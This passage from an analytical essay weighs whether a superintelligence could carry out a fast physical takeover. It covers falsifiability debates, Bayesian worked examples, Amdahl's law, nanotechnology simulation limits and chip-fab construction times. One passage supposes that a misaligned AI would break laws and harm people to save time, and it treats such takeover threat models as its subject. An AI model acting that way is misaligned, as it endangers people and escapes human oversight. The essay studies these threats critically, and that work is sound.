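Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) of the AI company Mechanize made a related charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is chiefly about AI motives, and disputes the book's thesis that AIs trained by something like current methods would end up with alien preferences. It doesn't discuss how long factories take, so it doesn't show that claims about physical speed are untestable.

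Their standard is still useful here. They say it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing unfriendly superintelligence, and ask instead that the theory behind the prediction have support. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AIs but none about earlier systems. The bridge engineer meets this standard because her assumptions about steel apply to steel she can already test.

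It is less clear whether Yudkowsky and Soares fail this test. Barnett and colleagues say the pair's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Barnett and colleagues could answer that the natural version of the theory has failed and only a vaguer version survives, which is roughly what they say about its record. That would be a fair complaint, but it concerns how Yudkowsky and Soares have treated their theory over time, which is harder to show than a lack of predictions.

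The standard carries over to physical speed quite well. Today's AIs don't sleep, and people can run many copies of them at once. If human limits cause most of the delay in laboratories and building sites, then removing some of those limits should save some of the time, long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A laboratory that hands its planning and scheduling to AIs should finish comparable experiments sooner, and a defender of the claim can say how much sooner. This makes speed easier to test than motives. Barnett and colleagues compare suspicion of friendly AIs to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. Good behaviour is compatible with hidden bad motives, so it is hard to interpret as evidence, but people can measure whether a factory opens three months early.

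Their argument applies less well if speed comes from a threshold. Like Brooks, they expect AIs to pass through many intermediate stages between powerless and unstoppable. But a defender might think that robots and laboratories will improve only slightly until some AI designs working nanotechnology, after which everything becomes fast. That defender would expect slow progress before the threshold. This defense is legitimate if the defender has a reason to believe in the threshold and can say what would show that it isn't there. A defender who mentions the threshold only after the AI-run laboratory turns out to be slow has returned to the strong reading.

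Barnett had made a similar complaint when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), where Yudkowsky works, set out its communications strategy. He wrote that a model that supports confident predictions of doom should also yield new predictions about the world before doom. According to Barnett, Yudkowsky replied that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between.

It is sometimes possible to predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but it will predictably beat a human opponent. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. Barnett's supporters pointed to other cases, such as an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth and can also say where it will appear in the sky beforehand.

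The chess and decay examples both depend on a long record. People trust Stockfish because it has won so many games, and they know the half-life because physicists have watched many atoms of the same kind decay. No superintelligence has a record of building things. A fast-takeover forecast also includes a deadline, which confidence about who would win can't establish. People can know that Stockfish will win without knowing that it will win within ten moves, and even a perfect player can't give checkmate on its first move.

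### Are the critics' theories any more testable?

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about the risks of superintelligence, invented the word "vulgopopperian" for people who know a little Popper and use it to put the whole burden of proof on their opponents. They are fond of the asymmetry between "all swans are white" and "at least one swan isn't white", which is the same as the one between Popper's laws of nature and his white ravens. They look for a similar asymmetry in every dispute and always conclude that their own view should stand until somebody disproves it.

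Häggström was answering two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi. The dispute was about whether people could build a superintelligence by 2100, not how fast a superintelligence could build factories. By Häggström's account, his colleagues treated superintelligence like the non-white swan. They would assume nobody could build one by 2100 until someone did, and they dismissed arguments to the contrary as showing "mere logical possibility".

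He then imagined an opposite vulgopopperian, whom he called O.V. According to O.V., if people can't build a superintelligence by 2100, some definite obstacle must prevent them, perhaps a theorem about how hard it is to search for the right design. Until someone identifies the obstacle, O.V. will assume that people can build one. Häggström thought both rules were arbitrary and that the two hypotheses should bear the same burden of proof.

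Disputes about speed involve the same pair of rules. One side asks for an example of a six-month takeover, the other asks for a law of physics that forbids it, and each assumes it is right unless the other side can produce one. Häggström's objection holds against both, but that doesn't make them equally likely to be right at the outset. "Within six months" covers a small part of the possible range and "later than that, or never" covers the rest, so anyone who predicts the short period needs some positive reason for it, whether or not Popper was right about falsifiability.

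He also describes an exchange in which Dubhashi compared worrying about AI catastrophe to worrying that a black hole created at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, would destroy the world. The reply was that physicists had given strong arguments that a black hole disaster was improbable, and that no comparable work existed for AI. A sceptic about fast takeover could respond by carefully calculating how long the necessary physical steps must take, which would help their case much more than demanding proof again.

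In the discussion that followed MIRI's strategy, one participant argued that falsifiability is a symmetric relation between two theories. If both make the same predictions until a certain date, no observation before then can favour either, so a critic can't reject one as untestable and accept the other on that basis. On this view, the critic should say that the theories agree for now, and that the critic has other reasons for preferring one and doesn't expect to change their mind before that date.

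Another participant objected that "falsifiable" doesn't normally mean this, and compared the prediction that Jesus will return with the prediction that he won't. A return tomorrow would refute the second prediction, but a day without one would refute neither. So only the prediction that he won't return is falsifiable in any finite time, whatever the merits of either. The first participant replied that each day without a return is a tiny piece of evidence against a theory that gave some chance of a return that day.

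The sceptic and the defender were both right, because they were talking about different things. In Popper's logical sense, the statement "no route to takeover within six months exists" is falsifiable, since a single such takeover would refute it, while "some route exists" isn't. The sceptic's claim therefore has the better logical form. But a takeover can succeed or fail only after someone has built a superintelligence. Until then, the sceptic's claim is at no more risk of refutation than the defender's, unless one of them adds a claim about the present. What they can learn from evidence in the meantime depends on how probable each theory makes that evidence, which the logical form doesn't determine.

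An untestable claim can still be true. Astronomers expect that in about a hundred billion years most other galaxies will have faded from view. A civilisation living then might correctly guess that billions of them exist, but it would have no way to check. Similarly, the strong reading's untestability doesn't show that a superintelligence would be slow. It does mean that a defender who is 95% sure of a six-month takeover can't have become so sure because many observations failed to count against the strong reading, since no observation could have counted against it.

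### What slow automation should do to a belief

Saying that evidence "doesn't count" is a statement about probabilities, and Bayes' theorem shows what it commits a person to. Let F be the claim that a takeover attempt by a superintelligence would succeed fast, and let S be the observation that people are automating factories, laboratories and robots slowly. Then

P(F given S) = P(S given F) × P(F) / [P(S given F) × P(F) + P(S given not-F) × P(not-F)]

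Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the numbers below are only illustrations. Suppose 1,000 possible worlds fit what someone knows before looking at automation, and F is true in 300 of them. That person starts with a 30% belief in fast takeover.

Saying that "the slow factories don't matter" has to mean that slow automation is equally likely whether or not takeover would be fast. If that probability is 0.9, and takeover would be fast in 300 of 1,000 possible worlds, then automation is slow in 270 of those 300 worlds and in 630 of the other 700. Learning that automation is slow leaves 900 worlds. Takeover would be fast in 270 of them, so the belief that it would be fast stays at 30%.

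Now suppose slow automation is somewhat less likely if takeover would be fast, say 0.6 instead of 0.9. Someone might think so because a world where a superintelligence can build things in weeks is probably also one where ordinary engineers can speed things up a fair amount. Slow automation then occurs in 180 of the 300 worlds where takeover would be fast, and still in 630 of the 700 where it wouldn't. The probability of fast takeover falls from 30% to 180/810, or about 22%, so slow automation counts against it without settling the question.

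We can also treat the no-human-limits claim as a hypothesis that might be false. Suppose that, if takeover would be fast, the claim has an even chance of being true. If it is true, people are the reason automation is slow today, so slow automation is compatible with a fast takeover and has probability 0.9. If it is false, takeover can be fast only because physical processes are easy to speed up. People should then be automating quickly already, so slow automation has probability 0.1. In worlds without fast takeover, slow automation still has probability 0.9.

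The claim that a superintelligence would escape human limits is true in 150 of the 300 fast-takeover worlds. Automation is slow in 135 of those 150, but in only 15 of the 150 where the claim is false. Slow automation therefore occurs in 150 fast-takeover worlds and 630 others, so observing it lowers the probability of fast takeover to 150/780, or about 19%. But it raises the probability of the claim, given fast takeover, from 50% to 135/150, or 90%.

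This may explain part of the dispute. A defender who assumes fast takeover will find the no-human-limits claim more convincing with every slow factory, and will be right to, given that assumption. The probability that fast takeover and the claim are both true has also risen slightly, from 15% to about 17%. But fast takeover as a whole has become less likely, because the slow factories have nearly ruled out fast takeover without the claim.

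Further slow cases change little. If each is independent of the others and has the same probabilities, belief in fast takeover keeps falling but never goes below 150/850, or about 17.6%. This is because the no-human-limits claim is true in the fast-takeover worlds that remain, and slowness is exactly as likely in those worlds as in worlds without fast takeover. With these numbers, slow cases still count against fast takeover despite the claim, but most of the drop comes from the first one.

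The same probabilities determine what fast automation would have done, since people see either slow automation or its opposite.

| Assumption | Chance of slowness if takeover would be fast | Chance of slowness otherwise | Belief after slow automation | Belief after fast automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness is equally likely either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |
| Slowness is less likely if takeover would be fast | 0.6 | 0.9 | 22% | 63% |
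| The no-human-limits claim has an even chance, given fast takeover | 0.5 | 0.9 | 19% | 68% |

A defender who says that slow cases aren't evidence holds the position in the top row, where fast cases aren't evidence either. They can't dismiss the fifteen-year mine and then cite the burst of innovation during the Second World War as support for a fast takeover. If learning that a project went fast would have raised their confidence in a fast takeover, learning that it went slowly must lower it.

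Defenders can fairly reply that the two changes needn't be the same size. In the middle row, slow automation lowers the belief by eight percentage points and fast automation raises it by thirty-three. Slow automation was the likely result, so it is weak evidence, while fast automation would have been a surprise. A defender may therefore respond much more strongly to very fast automation than to most cases of slow automation, as long as the slow cases still lower their belief somewhat. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the rises and falls cancel out: 0.81 × 22.2% + 0.19 × 63.2% = 30%.

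It also makes sense to set a slow case aside because of what caused the delay. If a mine waited ten years for a permit, the wait is almost no evidence of how fast a machine could dig. But the fast cases need the same scrutiny. A wartime project may have gone fast because a government gave it unlimited money and the country's best engineers, or because others had already done the slow research. Someone who adjusts the slow cases for permit delays should also adjust the fast ones for these advantages, and both kinds of case will then be more informative.

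### "Some bottleneck will always appear"

Sceptics can protect their view from disproof just as well, because whenever an AI speeds up one step of a process, they can say that another step will hold everything back. If it designs experiments in seconds, someone still has to run them. If robots run them, the robots need parts, and if robots make the parts, the factories need metal.

Pointing to bottlenecks is often reasonable. If people can remove only the sixty-two human-bound days from the ninety-day factory job, it still takes twenty-eight days. That is about 3.2 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast planner could not improve on it. The argument becomes hard to test when a sceptic says that *some* bottleneck will always prevent a fast takeover, without saying which one or how long it would take. A fast takeover would refute this claim, so it is falsifiable in the way that "no black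 swans exist" is. Before a superintelligence exists, though, the claim doesn't rule out any advance. Each time engineers remove a bottleneck, the sceptic can point to another, because physical work involves so many steps.

On the other questions, the mirror claim does about as well as the strong reading. It can't be tested separately until someone names the bottleneck. The idea is old, but people usually propose a particular bottleneck only after the previous one has gone. The claim fits what Kelly and Brooks believed about the difference between thinking and doing, but this again proves little.

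The calculation is similar too. Suppose a sceptic is 70% confident that takeover would not be fast, and then AI greatly speeds up a step that everyone had thought was slow. Suppose also that this breakthrough had a probability of 0.9 if takeover would be fast. If takeover would not be fast, the claim that a new bottleneck will always appear has an even chance of being true, and the breakthrough has a probability of 0.9 if that claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. After the breakthrough, the sceptic's confidence should fall from 70% to about 56%, while belief that a new bottleneck will always appear, given that takeover would not be fast, should rise from 50% to 90%. However many further breakthroughs followed, the sceptic's confidence would stay at about 54% or above.

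A sceptic who gives such breakthroughs no weight also has to give up some evidence. If speeding up a step wouldn't have changed their belief, then finding that the step is still slow can't support it. They can't cite slow factories as evidence that physical processes are hard to speed up, then dismiss every factory that speeds up because another bottleneck remains.

The LessWrong reader who objected to *The industrial explosion* did better than this by naming a bottleneck, new mines, and giving figures for how long they take. If the objection is that no new mine can get through planning, permits and construction in less than the 4.4 years those figures add up to, a mine that took three would disprove it. Brooks's claim that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to spread than people in the field imagine can also be tested, though someone would have to record those people's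 expectations before measuring the spread.

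## What grounds are there for the claim apart from the slowness it explains?

Defenders also have reasons for the no-human-limits claim that don't start from a slow factory. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give several in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website for their book. They argue that experiments might well slow an AI down, but much less than most people expect. If their reasons hold up without relying on any takeover forecast, the claim has the separate support that the strong reading lacked.

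### A shopping trip and Amdahl's law

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by conceding that a civilisation that thought a thousand times as fast as humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast. They compare it to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one hour picking out groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 0.2 hours, so the trip takes 1.2 hours, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop, so no vehicle can make the trip more than three times as fast.

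Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share p of a job goes k times as fast and the rest goes no faster, the speed of the whole job rises by

gain = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

As k grows, the gain approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. For the shopper, p is two-thirds, so the limit is three. For a research project, let p be the share of time people spend thinking, and suppose they spend the rest waiting for something to happen in the world.

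| Share of time spent thinking | Gain if thought is 1,000 times as fast | Gain if thought is 10,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 91 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 909 |

Making thought another ten times as fast hardly helps unless thinking takes up nearly all of a project's time. So the two sides mostly disagree about how much of the work faster thought can't speed up. However clever the AI is, a thirty-year project can finish in six months only if that part of the work takes less than six months.

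Yudkowsky and Soares think the shopping example is too pessimistic, because it treats the hour in the shop as fixed. A shopper could phone ahead and have the groceries packed. If the rest of the job goes m times as fast, then

gain = 1 / [(1 − p)/m + p/k]

With the order packed in advance, the hour might shrink to six minutes, and the whole trip would take 0.3 hours, ten times as fast as before. The old limit of three no longer applies, but someone now has to say how large m is. Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a figure, saying only that the constraint from experiments is "likely to be a lot weaker than it may intuitively seem". This is the middle reading without a number, so the claim depends on their reasons for thinking that m is large.

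### Six ways to spend less time on experiments

Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways thinking can save laboratory time. Sometimes it makes a test unnecessary because earlier observations already contain the answer. Their example is AIs that learn to control robots, in some cases purely in simulation. This is good evidence because engineers can measure it today by comparing how many hours a robot needs with and without simulated practice. But the simulator depends on physics that people have already measured.

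An experimenter can also look for a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many fast, unreliable tests side by side. If a quick test is right 70% of the time, the majority result from 21 runs will be right about 97% of the time. But this works only if the errors are independent. If the test is misleading because mice differ from people, for instance, 21 tests on mice will probably all mislead in the same way.

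Another method is to test many things in one experiment and do more thinking afterwards to work out what the results mean. Suppose exactly one of 128 ingredients stops a glue from setting. A chemist could test each ingredient in its own batch, or number the ingredients from 0 to 127 in binary and make seven batches, one for each digit position, each containing the ingredients with a 1 in that position. Writing 1 for each batch that fails to set and 0 for each that sets gives the bad ingredient's number. The chemist needs seven tests instead of 128, but still has to wait a day if the glue takes a day to set.

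Better equipment can help too, for example by letting a laboratory fill many orders at once. The last method is to prepare for the ten most likely answers and skip the test. Yudkowsky and Soares mention GPS satellites, which they say carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't. In the more usual account, a test satellite launched in 1977 had a correction that engineers could switch on, but either version illustrates the idea. This method gets harder as the number of unknowns grows. If a design depends on thirty separate facts, and the ten best guesses for each include the right answer 95% of the time, they cover all thirty only about 21% of the time.

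Human scientists already use all of these methods to some extent, so believing in them doesn't require assuming a fast takeover. They make the middle reading more plausible. However, several of them reduce the number of tests without shortening each one, and Kelly's complaint about cells was that a single test can take a long time.

### The genome, space probes and the 1919 eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a historical example. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years with improved methods and equipment. People noticed what was slowing them down and worked on it, as an AI presumably would.

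The total saving was two years out of fifteen, or about 13%. The last two years are more encouraging for defenders, but the researchers could work that fast only because they and others had spent the earlier years improving the machines. A superintelligence could probably have improved them sooner. We can't tell how much sooner from the project's history, because we'd need to know how long the engineers spent thinking and how long waiting for prototypes.

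The comparison between software and space probes is better. Software engineers can release something that half works and fix it later, because software is easy to change. Probe engineers can't, so they think much harder beforehand and fit general-purpose instruments that people can control from Earth. This shows that the number of experiments people run depends partly on how much time and money they take, and that people can manage with fewer when they have to. But probe engineers also avoid test flights by doing many tests on the ground, where they shake, heat and freeze the hardware before launch.

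The third example is general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists waited eight years to test the theory on new data, until Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington's observations of the eclipse of 29 May 1919 showed the Sun bending starlight by the amount Einstein predicted. They argue that the wait didn't delay any real progress, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit and careful thinkers could see that it was right. They think scientists insist on new observations because people are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat, and that a better reasoner wouldn't need that rule.

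Yudkowsky and Soares have a point about Mercury. Einstein's theory had no number he could adjust until it gave 43 arcseconds, so the old data tested it quite severely. Their figure of eight years is less convincing. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915, which makes the wait for the eclipse measurement about three and a half years. Eight years fits his 1911 prediction, which gave only about half the correct bending of starlight. He fixed this by thinking harder, without any eclipse measurement, and that supports Yudkowsky and Soares. But an engineer who had built something using the 1911 figure would have had to rebuild it.

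They add that a more competent civilisation could have tested the theory sooner by building telescopes to look for the effects of black holes, or, if it already had space flight, in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. Nobody had space flight in 1915, and the estimate of less than a day leaves out the time needed to build the rockets. A takeover forecast has to include the time needed to build any equipment the AI requires that doesn't already exist.

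### What could an AI learn from a falling apple?

Yudkowsky made a bolder argument in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. On an imaginary Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that seems to encode a picture from another universe. The picture contains 4,194,304 bits and takes about a month and a half to arrive. People have ten years to study it before the next one comes, and they work out much of the other universe's physics from a handful of pictures.

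Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame and would be seriously considering it, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

He accepts that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits can at best pick out one of about a million equally likely hypotheses. Repeated data adds nothing, and a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks people who hear of a limit assume it is close to what they're used to. A webcam picture can contain millions of bits, so the limit could be far above that.

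In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to the apple passage. Newton's theory implies that two apples attract each other. For two 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple little more than a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal gives a tenth of that distance, but the slip doesn't affect the argument). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times that force. No webcam could detect the attraction, so it would record two apples falling side by side without approaching each other, which would look like evidence against Newton's theory to someone who didn't know about the Earth.

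Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction, but he used lead balls of about 160 kg, a special balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. titotal concludes from this that observations have to suit their purpose, and that someone often has to build equipment to make them. More frames of the falling apple don't help once the AI knows that it accelerates steadily. At the end, titotal reveals that the example pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

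This objection is strong against the idea that an AI could *know* general relativity from three frames, but Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be considering the theory, as titotal partly acknowledges. A very fast thinker can easily include the right hypothesis in a list, but it needs evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses to know which one to rely on. Someone building a machine needs to know that too, unless the machine would work under every hypothesis on the list. A summary that accompanied LessWrong's rerun of the essay makes the more modest claim that people could deduce principles like Galileo's account of falling bodies from one or two frames, which is much closer to what titotal would accept.

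Yudkowsky's own story also shows that new data can settle questions that years of thought leave open. After a planet of geniuses has worked on the first picture for ten years, two leading theories of it survive. The second picture quickly rules one of them out, and the third forces a major change to the equations people had favoured.

### Amodei on where more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that we should ask how much a task would benefit from extra intelligence, and what would hold it back once intelligence was plentiful. An economist might ask the same about pilots, since an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed.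 He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that they would add very little.

The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, complexity, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Complexity limits prediction because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If a forecast's error grows tenfold every three days, making the starting measurements a thousand times as accurate extends the forecast by only nine days. He also agrees with Kelly that brilliant physicists can't choose between theories without data from an accelerator, though smarter ones might build the next accelerator faster.

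His most useful point for judging a deadline is that experiments have a certain delay, or latency, and that researchers have to repeat some of them in sequence because each depends on what the last one showed. If a project needs N rounds in sequence and each takes time L, it can't take less than

N × L

With two-week rounds, an AI could fit only thirteen into six months, even if it ran a thousand experiments side by side in each round. The methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe are ways of reducing N or L, so a defender could use this formula as easily as a sceptic. A defender who thinks a superintelligence would need five rounds where people need five hundred could give reasons for that estimate.

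Amodei thinks these limits will constrain intelligence at first, but that it will increasingly find ways round all of them except the laws of physics. Researchers might, for example, learn to do in a dish what they now do in live animals. A bottleneck can therefore be real this year and gone in ten years, which counts against both sceptics who say "never" and defenders who say "within six months".

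Amodei also gives evidence that human insight limits biology now. He estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck or patient searching. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years or so to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Some of that time went on experiments to find out what CRISPR did, so slow thinking doesn't explain the whole delay. Still, this is independent evidence for the no-human-limits claim, and it is better than the hot-air balloon because it concerns modern science. Amodei roughly estimates a speed-up of at least tenfold for such discoveries. He thinks a hundredfold might be possible, but he is very sceptical that biologists could make a hundred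 years of progress in one, because too many things would have to go right the first time. At ten times the speed, thirty years of work would still take three years.

In a discussion of Amodei's essay, a LessWrong reader said of most of his bottlenecks that they didn't know how anyone could be confident there were "0 ways to speed them up or circumvent them". That is a good objection to the claim that a bottleneck will last forever, but Amodei doesn't need that claim, and he describes several such ways himself. To disagree with a six-month forecast, he only needs to think that finding a way round, building it and checking that it works would take longer than six months.

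One of Amodei's limits becomes weaker in a takeover. He assumes that a well-behaved AI wouldn't break laws or harm people to save time, and he notes that an AI without those scruples is a different problem. A misaligned superintelligence might wait for a permit to avoid attention, but not out of respect for the law. It would still face the same limits as anyone else on how fast cells grow.

### Does the world set a speed limit?

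The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for slowness in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which improved through a similar loop of practice and correction. In a few hours, AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Self-driving cars went through their loop for more than two decades. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. Developers couldn't run this loop faster because a car that makes a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

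The comparison shows that the same kind of learning can be thousands of times slower in the physical world than in a game. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because much of the delay came from people's unwillingness to let cars crash. An AI that didn't care about the victims could accept more crashes, at least until people stopped it from using cars. Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument that doesn't depend on caution. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading and may have to learn it separately in each industry or firm. A superintelligence might pick this knowledge up quickly if it could watch the organisation at work.

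Narayanan and Kapoor also challenge the idea of "human limits". People today have roughly the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can do vastly more because they have better knowledge and tools. On this view, we should compare a future AI with people who have AI tools of their own, rather than with an unaided person. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that nothing in evolution would have driven human abilities to their maximum. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they answer that he has missed their point, since they don't think biology sets the level of human ability.

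Alexander is right that evolving on the savanna doesn't guarantee that people with good tools are near the best possible performance. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about tools, people will start removing delays caused by human limits from their own projects before any superintelligence exists. The gap between them and a superintelligence would then be smaller than today's records suggest, and any remaining slowness would be better evidence about physical limits.

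Their guide also warns supporters that a disappointing new AI model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, just as a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it, because their argument concerns how AI spreads and not how capable it is. This is at least consistent, since they discount results that seem to favour their view as well as those that seem to count against it. But they don't claim to know what happens once AI is far more advanced than the kind they describe, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. Their argument therefore supports slowness in the years before a superintelligence much more directly than slowness after it.

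### Can simulation replace the nanotechnology laboratory?

The two sides' sharpest disagreement about experiments concerns molecular nanotechnology. If an AI could design molecular machines entirely by calculation, N might be close to one. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* argues that it couldn't, because although physicists know the laws that govern atoms very well, nobody can use them to simulate a large, complicated machine in full. People use approximations instead and check them in the laboratory. By this argument, an AI would have to do the same, building prototypes and studying how they failed.

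The obstacle is partly the amount of calculation. In density functional theory, a popular approximation, the number of steps grows roughly as n³, where n measures the size of the system. For some more accurate methods, it grows as n⁷. A system ten times as big therefore takes about a thousand times as much work with density functional theory and ten million times as much with the n⁷ methods. The faster method, in its ordinary forms, is poor at describing the weak attractions between neighbouring molecules, which can matter a lot when tiny parts touch. A superintelligence might well invent a better approximation, but it would still need a way to find out where it goes wrong, and people mostly do that by comparing calculations with measurements.

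Yudkowsky replied that this way of thinking has a bad record. In 2008 people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold, but AlphaFold 2, an AI nowhere near superintelligent, later predicted a great many protein structures. He added that a designer has an easier task than a biologist because the designer can choose unusually predictable molecules.

His second point seems right to the extent that such molecules exist and can do the job. AlphaFold also shows that people can badly overestimate how hard a problem is when they imagine solving it by brute calculation. But as Yudkowsky said, AlphaFold found patterns in "an existing database of biological proteins", which experimenters had spent decades filling. AlphaFold saved an enormous amount of laboratory work because they had already done a lot of it, and designers of new molecular machines have no comparable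 database to learn from.

Other readers suggested ways to manage with less data. An AI could use computationally demanding simulations only for a few basic parts and treat those parts as known, as chip designers do with transistors. It could also leave generous safety margins. One reader quoted Eric Drexler, a pioneer of the field, who pointed out that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Drexler also observed that engineers don't calculate the strength of a particular steel, but look it up in a table or pull on a sample until it breaks. The steel example supports both sides, since a good designer can do a lot with a table of strengths, but someone had to break samples to produce the table.

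In 2023 titotal published *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, a longer investigation of one proposed kind of nanotechnology, with help on the experimental side from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. One LessWrong reader liked much of it but thought its evidence "basically doesn't relate to resolving the disagreement", which was about a superintelligence. titotal replied that the post examined one method and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole.

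The reader was right about some kinds of evidence. If a research group failed because it ran out of money, its failure is very little evidence about what a superintelligence could do. But if a calculation predicts that a reaction will work and the reaction fails in the laboratory, the failure is evidence about the molecules and the calculation, whoever was in charge. A critic would have a stronger argument if they could show that the steps in a proposed design need more energy than its surroundings could supply. A more intelligent system couldn't make that design work, though it might find a different one.

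Experimenters have made some progress since then. According to a company scientist's biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, CBN Nano Technologies in 2026 reported the first cases of mechanosynthesis, which means using a positioned tool to add or remove atoms. The company reportedly removed hydrogen, carbon and silicon, and added carbon atoms in pairs. This is the company's own account, and adding a pair of atoms is far simpler than building a machine that copies itself. The scientist joined the company's predecessor in 2008 and now manages its modelling and simulation division, so its staff had been simulating these reactions for years before the reported demonstration. We can't tell from this how many of those years a superintelligence would have needed. But future AIs can check their simulations against measurements from each successful experiment, so they may need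 fewer rounds of laboratory work than an AI starting today would.

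## How much of an observed delay comes from people?

Defenders of the no-human-limits claim say that people cause most of the delay in physical work. For work that people already do, we can check this without a superintelligence by comparing organisations that do the same job at different speeds, or by taking people out of a process and timing what is left.

Suppose one bakery takes ten hours to make a loaf and the fastest bakery in town takes four. If T is the slower time and T_fast the faster one, the share of the slow bakery's delay that someone could have removed is

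s ≥ 1 − T_fast/T

which here is at least 60%. It is "at least" because the fast bakers are people too and probably waste some time of their own. So the comparison refutes a sceptic who says that bread simply takes ten hours, but it can't refute a defender who says that an even better baker would need only one. It also assumes that both bakeries start from flour. If the fast one buys ready-made dough, its four hours leave out part of the job.

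Suppose machines run the fast bakery overnight with nobody there, and a loaf still takes three hours. People can't be causing those three hours by kneading slowly or going home. The result counts against a defender who blamed human limits for nearly all of the ten hours. The defender can reply that another method would be faster, but has to name one, such as using a different yeast, so that someone can test it.

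### Chip factories in different countries

Computer chip factories, or fabs, are a good case for comparison because many countries have built them and the dates are on record. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) examined about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, production started 682 days after construction began.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
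|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

Cutting Southeast Asia's average to Japan's would shorten it by 25%. The gap is larger for recent American fabs. The US average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan averaged 642. If the fabs were similar, at least 30% of the American time was removable.

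Some of the difference in build times between countries comes from what they were building. Among the largest fabs, those that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the thin disc of silicon on which a fab makes many chips at once), China was the fastest of five regions at 655 days and Taiwan the slowest at 731, though Taiwan had only a few such projects.

VerWey's count also leaves out the time before construction starts. According to Semiconductor Digest, an American fab takes 38 months from permits and design to the first wafers, and a European one takes 34. 3DTested's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives a figure of about 19 months for Taiwan. If that comparison is fair, at least half of the American time could be removed. An American company reportedly owned one very large fab that was built in Taiwan in about 20 months, so American ownership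 doesn't explain the delay.

Most of the explanations for the gap involve human limits. 3DTested blames slow permits and construction that doesn't run around the clock. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a finding that permits for larger American fabs can take 12 to 18 months, which alone could account for most of the 19-month gap. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* adds that construction workers are scarce in the United States and that few American builders have experience with large fabs.

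Physics therefore does not require a fab to take three years. But no region in VerWey's table averages less than nineteen months from the start of construction. A large fab may hold 2,000 machines that need more than 50,000 connections to power, water, gases and chemicals. A bigger crew could make many of these connections at once, but the machines have to be built first. Shipping just one of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, takes 40 freight containers, 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

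A takeover that needed a new fab within six months would have to cut Taiwan's 19 months by another two-thirds. No country's builders are known to come close to that speed. The comparison doesn't rule it out, but the defender needs other evidence that the rest of the cut is possible.

### Colossus

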